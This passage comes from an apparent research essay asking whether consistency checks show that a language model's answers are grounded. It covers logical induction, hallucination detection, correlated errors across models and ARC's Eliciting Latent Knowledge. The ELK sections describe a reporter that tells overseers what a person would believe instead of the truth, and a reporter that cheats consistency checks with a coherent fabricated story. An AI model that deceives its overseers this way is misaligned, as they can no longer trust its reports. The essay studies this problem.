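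Of the people asked, 73% made both of these choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning \$240 and a 75% chance of losing \$760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning \$250 and a 75% chance of losing \$750, which is clearly better, but only 3% of people made them. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already worked out, all of them picked the better one.

### Becoming coherent over time

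Probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already worked out all the consequences of what it knows. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is 7. This follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a reasoner with coherent probabilities must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who sensibly gives it 10%, because there are ten possible digits, is incoherent. The usual test for coherence, whether a set of bets can guarantee the reasoner a loss, is too strict here because, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains, a bookmaker can win for certain just by knowing a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't.

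In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) proposed a weaker test. In their setup, a process proves more theorems every day. On day $n$, the reasoner gives each statement $\phi$ a probability $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, which is also the price of a ticket worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true. Traders can buy and sell tickets at these prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. "Efficiently computable" means, roughly, that the time it takes to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

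Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard and that a logical inductor's probabilities eventually settle down. If the price of a ticket kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. The final probabilities are coherent for a similar reason. If the tickets for a statement and its negation settled at a total of 90 cents, a trader could keep buying both, since one of them must be worth \$1.

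A reasoner that only has to become coherent eventually can contradict itself before then. Until it finished running a program, it could give 100% probability both to the claim that the program will output 0 and to the claim that it will output 1, and still be coherent in the end. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out that requiring eventual coherence puts no constraint on any particular stage. Logical inductors do better than this requires, because they learn many logical patterns before they can prove the individual cases. If a reasoner never learned that the program can't give two different outputs, a trader who noticed this could exploit it repeatedly.

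These guarantees apply only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The test concerns unlimited profits, so no finite number of contradictions would make a reasoner fail it.

The theory still helps to distinguish contradictions that a reasoner can't easily remove by thinking from those that a good reasoner should soon learn to avoid. Errors about a digit of π may be unavoidable without a long calculation, but the rule that a statement and its negation have opposite answers is about as simple as a logical pattern can be. If a model solves difficult math problems but mishandles negation, limited computing power doesn't explain the failure.

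A language model also doesn't revise its beliefs between conversations, the way a logical inductor does every day. The closest equivalent is reasoning for longer before it answers, which has had mixed results. For example, a high reasoning setting made GPT-5.4 much better at nested negations but made it abstain on many more questions about "all" and "some".

### A slip or a lack of competence

Someone who knows how to add may still write 7 + 8 = 16 when tired. This is a performance error, since the person has the competence to get it right. A contradiction may likewise be a slip by a grounded reasoner, or it may come from a system that doesn't reason about the question at all.

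A tester can look for three signs: whether the error is systematic, whether it is tied to wording, and whether the model corrects it after seeing both answers together. Different causes should produce different combinations:

| Cause | Does the contradiction recur? | What does it depend on? | Does seeing both answers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Rarely | Mostly chance | Usually |
| Misread wording | Usually | A word or phrase, on any topic | Only if the wording becomes clear |
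| Separate compartments | Usually | The topic, format or setting | Usually |
| Pattern completion | Usually | How familiar the wording is | Not reliably |

Llama 2 70B gave most statements the same verdict as their negations, so its albatross answers were part of a pattern. GPT-5.4-mini's errors were concentrated in contrapositives and double negations, which suggests trouble with certain wordings or the inferences they require. GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts became almost perfectly coherent when it answered all the questions together. We would expect this from separate compartments, but the model may just have calculated later answers from earlier ones.

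Each sign can mislead. As with the reworded theorems, a model may repeat an answer every time while giving another answer almost the same probability, so the tester should also look at the probabilities or sample several replies. A model that is shown its earlier answers may change one only because the tester seems to want a change. To measure this, the tester can include pairs that don't conflict and see how often the model changes those too. When the tester knows the correct answer, they should also check which answer the model gives up, because dropping the correct one also removes the contradiction.

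A model may fail to correct a contradiction because it didn't detect it, like the participants in Tversky and Kahneman's study who saw both decisions but didn't combine them. Asking the model directly whether both answers can be true would distinguish this from a failure to understand the logic.

### Should a language model be coherent at all?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether standards of rationality apply to language models. It is irrational for a person to believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, but a toaster can't be irrational, because those standards don't apply to it.

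Hofweber and colleagues' answer depends on the model's training. A false belief is defective just because it is false, but imagining something false is not a defect. Pretraining adjusts a model only to predict text, so its internal states serve their purpose if they help with prediction, whether or not they are true. The text contains contradictions, and a model that has learned it well may reproduce them, whereas people learn from a world that contains none. They therefore conclude that norms of coherence don't generally apply to models that have only been pretrained.

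In their view, later training that rewards truthful answers can give a model's internal states the purpose of being true. Those states must then be coherent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. Connecting the model to a camera, or pretraining it on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. They acknowledge that human feedback poses a difficulty because it rewards what people believe is true rather than what is true.

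To apply norms of coherence to degrees of belief, they also need a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement $p$. They propose

$$cr(p) = \frac{a(p)}{a(p) + d(p)},$$

where $a(p)$ is the total probability that the model gives to replies such as "yes" or "sure" when asked "Is it the case that $p$?", and $d(p)$ is the total for replies such as "no". If these totals are 60% and 20%, and the other 20% goes to evasive replies, the model's degree of belief is 75%. The definition doesn't force its degrees of belief in $p$ and "not $p$" to add up to 100%, so a model can have beliefs in this sense and be incoherent.

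A contradiction is still hard to interpret when a model has been trained both to predict text and to be truthful, because the model may have either failed to be rational or successfully learned contradictory text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. They report that in a similar experiment, the model's probabilities seemed to reflect how contradictory the text was.

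This exposes a gap in the argument for necessity, because a model's answers may follow what people have written instead of the facts. Conflicting sources could well explain contradictions about a disputed historical date, but they are a poor explanation for the albatross contradiction, since hardly anyone writes that an albatross is not an organism.

A contradiction can be evidence against grounded reasoning even in a model that has no duty to be consistent. Similarly, two thermometers that give different temperatures for the same spot break no norm of rationality, but at least one of them is wrong.

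### One record, valid inference and a connection to the world

Consistency is closest to being necessary when "grounded" means a system draws all its answers about a fact from one stored representation. If that representation doesn't contradict itself, and the system interprets every question correctly and makes no slips, its answers will agree even when the representation is wrong. If a contradiction persists when the questions are clearly worded and repeatedly sampled, that is therefore strong evidence that no single representation produces the answers.

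Valid inference doesn't require consistency. The block-world program with two copies of its record reasoned correctly from each copy and still contradicted itself. A reasoner can also miss a distant consequence without reasoning invalidly. But a model that accepts a clearly worded statement and rejects its contrapositive, even with both in view, has failed at inference.

Connection to the world is the kind of grounding that least requires consistency. Two cameras above the same table can produce conflicting images of whether a block is there because one has a dirty lens, yet both are connected to the table. Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street were still about that street even while they contradicted one another.

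## Can a system be consistent without being grounded?

Answering 50% to every question is enough to pass most consistency checks on forecasts, so passing a few checks doesn't show much. Consistency is more convincing as a sign of grounding when a system gives definite answers and passes many kinds of check. The argument has three steps:

1. Many varied checks are hard to pass by matching wording.
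2. A system that passes them probably draws its answers from a common source.
3. That source is probably a representation of the facts, so the system is probably grounded.

Researchers sometimes infer grounding from much weaker evidence. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false statements by language models, describes sampling several answers to one question and treats answers with the same meaning as "suggesting factual grounding". A system that matches wording can pass this check easily because the question's wording never changes.

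The argument claims only that a consistent system is probably grounded. To refute it, a counterexample has to be reasonably likely, not just possible.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour without any intelligence. People can type only a limited number of sentences in that time, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every sensible conversation. To make the replies convincing, they would imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would respond. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next sentence. After the examiner replies, the machine picks again from the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and it repeats this process for the rest of the hour. Block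 considers the machine no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking.

Block was arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to converse sensibly, but his machine could also pass consistency checks. It picks conversations at random, so every conversation on the list would have to fit the same set of beliefs. The programmers would need to agree on what Aunt Bertha thinks about albatrosses before they wrote anything. The answers would then have a common source, as in step 2, but that source would be outside the machine.

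The machine stores each reply separately, so it has no single representation of a fact, and it makes no inferences. It is indirectly connected to the world, since its programmers knew about albatrosses, but its replies would stay the same if the facts later changed. Block answers a similar objection about current events by pointing out that a castaway who has missed 25 years of news can still be intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's conversation, not its internal process, shows its lack of intelligence. If that is right, a good enough examiner might expose the machine.

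Block also considers the objection that the machine is too big to exist. There are roughly $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which allows $10^{1500}$ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. Logical possibility is enough to refute a definition of intelligence, but it doesn't refute an argument about which systems are probably grounded, because nobody will ever test a machine of that size.

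Small lookup tables are a more realistic problem. Gu and Chen's benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families of five questions, so a table with 1,750 entries could get a perfect score. A model that had memorized the benchmark during training could do the same.

### Fictions and misconceptions

Suppose a model has learned about an invented country from a long novel and treats the country as real. In the novel, the capital is on a river that flows north to a port, so the model answers that the port is north of the capital and that the capital is not north of the port. The model reasons correctly from one stored map, but the map isn't connected to any real place.

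Unlike Block's machine, a system like this could easily exist, since an invented map takes up no more memory than a real one. Slocum and colleagues created something similar when they trained models on thousands of documents about a world where cakes bake at 450°F. Step 3 is weaker than step 2 because the answers may share a source that has nothing to do with the facts.

A systematic misconception is different because it concerns something real. A model that believes whales are fish may say that whales are not mammals and that the largest living animal is a fish. Both answers follow from that one belief. They refer to real whales, so the model has some connection to them, but it isn't grounded on this question because its answers don't track the facts. Similarly, a model may be consistent about a medical concept because it applies the same mistaken standard every time.

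More checks can expose a misconception if they link it to facts the model gets right. If a model says that whales are fish, that all fish have gills, and that whales don't have gills, it contradicts itself. To stay consistent, it would have to be wrong about gills too, and a tester could then ask about lungs. Such checks miss a misconception only if the model's related beliefs are also wrong, or if the tester never asks about them.

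### Coherence and the outside world

Philosophers have debated a similar argument about human beliefs. Coherentism holds that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. Erik Olsson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, describes two standard objections. The isolation objection is that coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another, so it is no guide to the world outside them. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent set of beliefs, other sets are equally coherent but incompatible with it.

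Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as beliefs about what one seems to see. A tester can do something similar by including questions with known answers. The model that learned from the novel would fail a question about whether the novel's country appears on a real map, however well its other answers fit together.

### When agreement is evidence of truth

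C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 how coherence can strengthen weak evidence. If several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, because they would be unlikely to invent the same falsehood.

For example, suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness has a 20% chance of knowing who did it and otherwise names a suspect at random. A witness therefore names the culprit 28% of the time and any particular innocent suspect 8% of the time. If one witness names John, the probability that he did it is 28%. If a second witness independently names him, the probability rises to 58%, and with a third it rises to 83%. But if the second and third witnesses only repeat what the first one told them, it stays at 28%.

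Lewis thought that each witness needed at least some credibility for this to work. Another philosopher, Laurence BonJour, argued in 1985 that independence was enough. Michael Huemer and Olsson later proved Lewis right, under the usual definition of independence. Let $A$ be the claim and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the witnesses' reports that it is true. If the reports are independent given whether $A$ is true, then

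$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \cdot \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \cdot \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg A)}.$$

A witness with no credibility is just as likely to make the report when it is false as when it is true. The last two fractions are then both 1, so the two reports provide no evidence, either separately or together. Huemer has since questioned whether this definition of independence is right.

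Even with credible, independent witnesses, a more coherent set of reports isn't always more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2003) found pairs of three-statement sets for which the more probable set depends on how reliable the sources are. Whichever set a coherence measure ranks higher, the other is more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Olsson (2005) proved a related result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing.

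The suspect example can illustrate Olsson's result. When two witnesses name John, their agreement is more striking if there are ten suspects than if there are two, so it scores higher on some measures of coherence. If each witness has a 50% chance of knowing who did it, John's guilt is more probable with ten suspects (93%) than with two (90%). But if each has only a 10% chance of knowing, his guilt is less probable with ten suspects (33%) than with two (60%).

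These theorems concern how well statements support one another, which takes more than an absence of contradictions. They also allow that more coherent sets of statements may tend to be more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures of coherence, higher coherence went with higher probability in most cases. But a tester can't infer how likely statements are to be true from a coherence score without knowing something about the source's reliability.

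### Twenty checks or one

Consistency checks, like witnesses, provide much more evidence when they are independent. Suppose a grounded system passes each check 98% of the time and a pattern completer passes 80% of the time. A single pass favors grounding by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1. If a system passes twenty independent checks, the ratios multiply:

$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.80}\right)^{20} \approx 58.$$

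If all twenty checks measure the same thing, such as whether the system understands the word "not", a system that passes one will pass them all, so the other nineteen add no evidence. The likelihood ratio stays at 1.2 to 1. Someone who gave the system a 10% chance of being grounded, with pattern completion as the only alternative, should raise this to about 87% after twenty independent passes, but only to 12% if the checks all measure the same thing.

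Real sets of checks usually fall in between. If the twenty checks form five independent groups of four, and the checks within each group measure the same thing, the ratio is about 2.8 to 1. Adding a new kind of check is therefore more useful than adding more examples of an old one.

A failure counts for more than a pass in this example. The grounded system fails 2% of checks and the pattern completer fails 20%, so each independent failure favors pattern completion by 10 to 1. Passing all twenty checks favors grounding by 58 to 1, but a single failure reduces that to about 4.7 to 1. With two failures, the evidence favors pattern completion by about 2.6 to 1.

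The calculation compares only two explanations. A model that answers from a coherent fiction might also pass 98% of the checks. If so, even a thousand independent checks wouldn't distinguish it from a grounded model. Passing the checks is strong evidence for step 2, that the answers have a common source, but not for step 3.

### Errors that a model repeats

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is like interviewing one witness many times. It can reveal that the witness is guessing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had models answer each question ten times and grouped the answers that implied one another, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. In the simplest version of their method, if a share $p_k$ of the answers falls in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

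$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

The semantic entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all mean the same thing, about 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and about 2.3 if they all differ in meaning. In one example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, so a randomly chosen wrong answer had about a 79% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen right one, compared with 50% for guessing. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors. They state that it doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

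In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.36 to 0.54. The low AUROC follows largely from the definition, because an answer whose meaning never varies has a semantic entropy of about zero, and no right answer can score below zero.

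In their tests on science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

Rewording a question can reveal some errors that repetition misses. Many people say two when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know that the ark was Noah's. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) looked for similar cases in language models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly without expressing doubt, and tried 30 paraphrases along with different instructions and sampling settings. Some errors disappeared in at least one version, which suggests that the model could access the right answer. Others persisted in every version, and existing methods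 had particular trouble detecting and correcting these. Kim and colleagues call the persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary errors.

A model that gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase of a question passes the invariance check. Signals from inside the model were more useful than its answers for detecting such errors, but Tan and colleagues found that even detectors that read a model's activations did worse on errors the model repeated.

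### Other models as witnesses

Models often make the same mistakes, so a second model, like repeated samples from one model, isn't a fully independent check. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

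In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this overlap, because models that agreed on the right answer would be marked as sharing an error. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

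Tan and colleagues report much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. This figure is compatible with the 60% figure, which covers only questions that both models got wrong, because Tan and colleagues also included questions that the second model got right. Adding information from a second model's activations improved their detection of self-consistent errors, so another model can be useful without being fully independent.

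Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 1% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 3.7%.

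Consistency checks can detect some of these shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave 15 open models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, they agree with each other and neither contradicts itself, so the check misses the error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that cases where both models accepted both claims revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' answers.

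Choosing models from different families made little difference. With one method of reading judgments from the models' activations, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% of the time when they came from different families. With another method, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

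### Answering as a person would

A system can also be consistent by predicting what a person would believe. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what will happen and what a security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the answers.

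Two different reporters could do equally well in training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's information about the diamond. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is there.

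The human simulator can still answer related questions consistently. A person who believes that the diamond is in the vault will also believe that the thief doesn't have it. The simulator's answers can follow validly from a single representation, but they track what a person would believe instead of where the diamond is. The probes that picked up Alice's opinion instead of a review's sentiment had a similar problem, and they could still satisfy the negation check.

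A simulator that copied ordinary people would also copy their inconsistencies, such as choosing differently when the same options are described in different words. But it could avoid most of these inconsistencies by simulating a careful person.

Comparing different situations may also expose the human simulator. Suppose two thefts are nearly identical, but only one thief leaves visible signs of tampering with the camera. The human simulator would report tampering only in that case, which might make a tester suspicious. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalizing a reporter for inconsistencies across situations.

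### Making ungrounded answers costly

The best defense of the argument from consistency is that ungrounded answers are hard to produce when the checks are novel, varied and unpredictable. A lookup table can be small if the tester uses a fixed set of questions. But suppose the tester describes a new scene each time, deciding independently whether each of 30 facts is true. There are $2^{30}$ possible scenes, more than a billion, and a table that stored a separate reply to every question about every scene would be enormous. A system that recorded the 30 facts and reasoned from them would need only the record and some rules. If a system of limited size does well on many randomly chosen scenes and questions, it very probably does something similar.

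This reply largely succeeds for steps 1 and 2, at least for the kinds of question the tester asks. It helps less with step 3, because working from a false representation of the world need not take more computation than working from a true one. Unpredictable checks make an isolated misconception harder to maintain, since more of the model's other answers have to change to fit it, but they don't necessarily make a coherent fiction harder to maintain.

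For the human simulator, Christiano and colleagues suggest that random checks could make honesty the easiest strategy. The reporter couldn't predict which other situations its answer had to fit, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Reporting what the predictor has inferred might then take less computation than making up answers that are consistent across all of them.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that consistency checks would always work, because a reporter (a model trained to answer questions about what a predictor knows) might learn to give whatever answers look consistent to a person. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. Cheating might also be easy, because the difficulty of fooling the checks depends mostly on how people understand the world, while the difficulty of translating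 honestly can grow with the complexity of the predictor. They admit that this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe how a reporter could cheat under a related proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more. The reporter uses the predictor's internal state like a random number to choose a possible world that fits the video, then answers as if that world were real. Its answers can form a coherent story that a person couldn't refute from the video. Opening the vault in some randomly chosen cases could expose the reporter, but that would test accuracy, because it compares the answers with the diamond's actual location.
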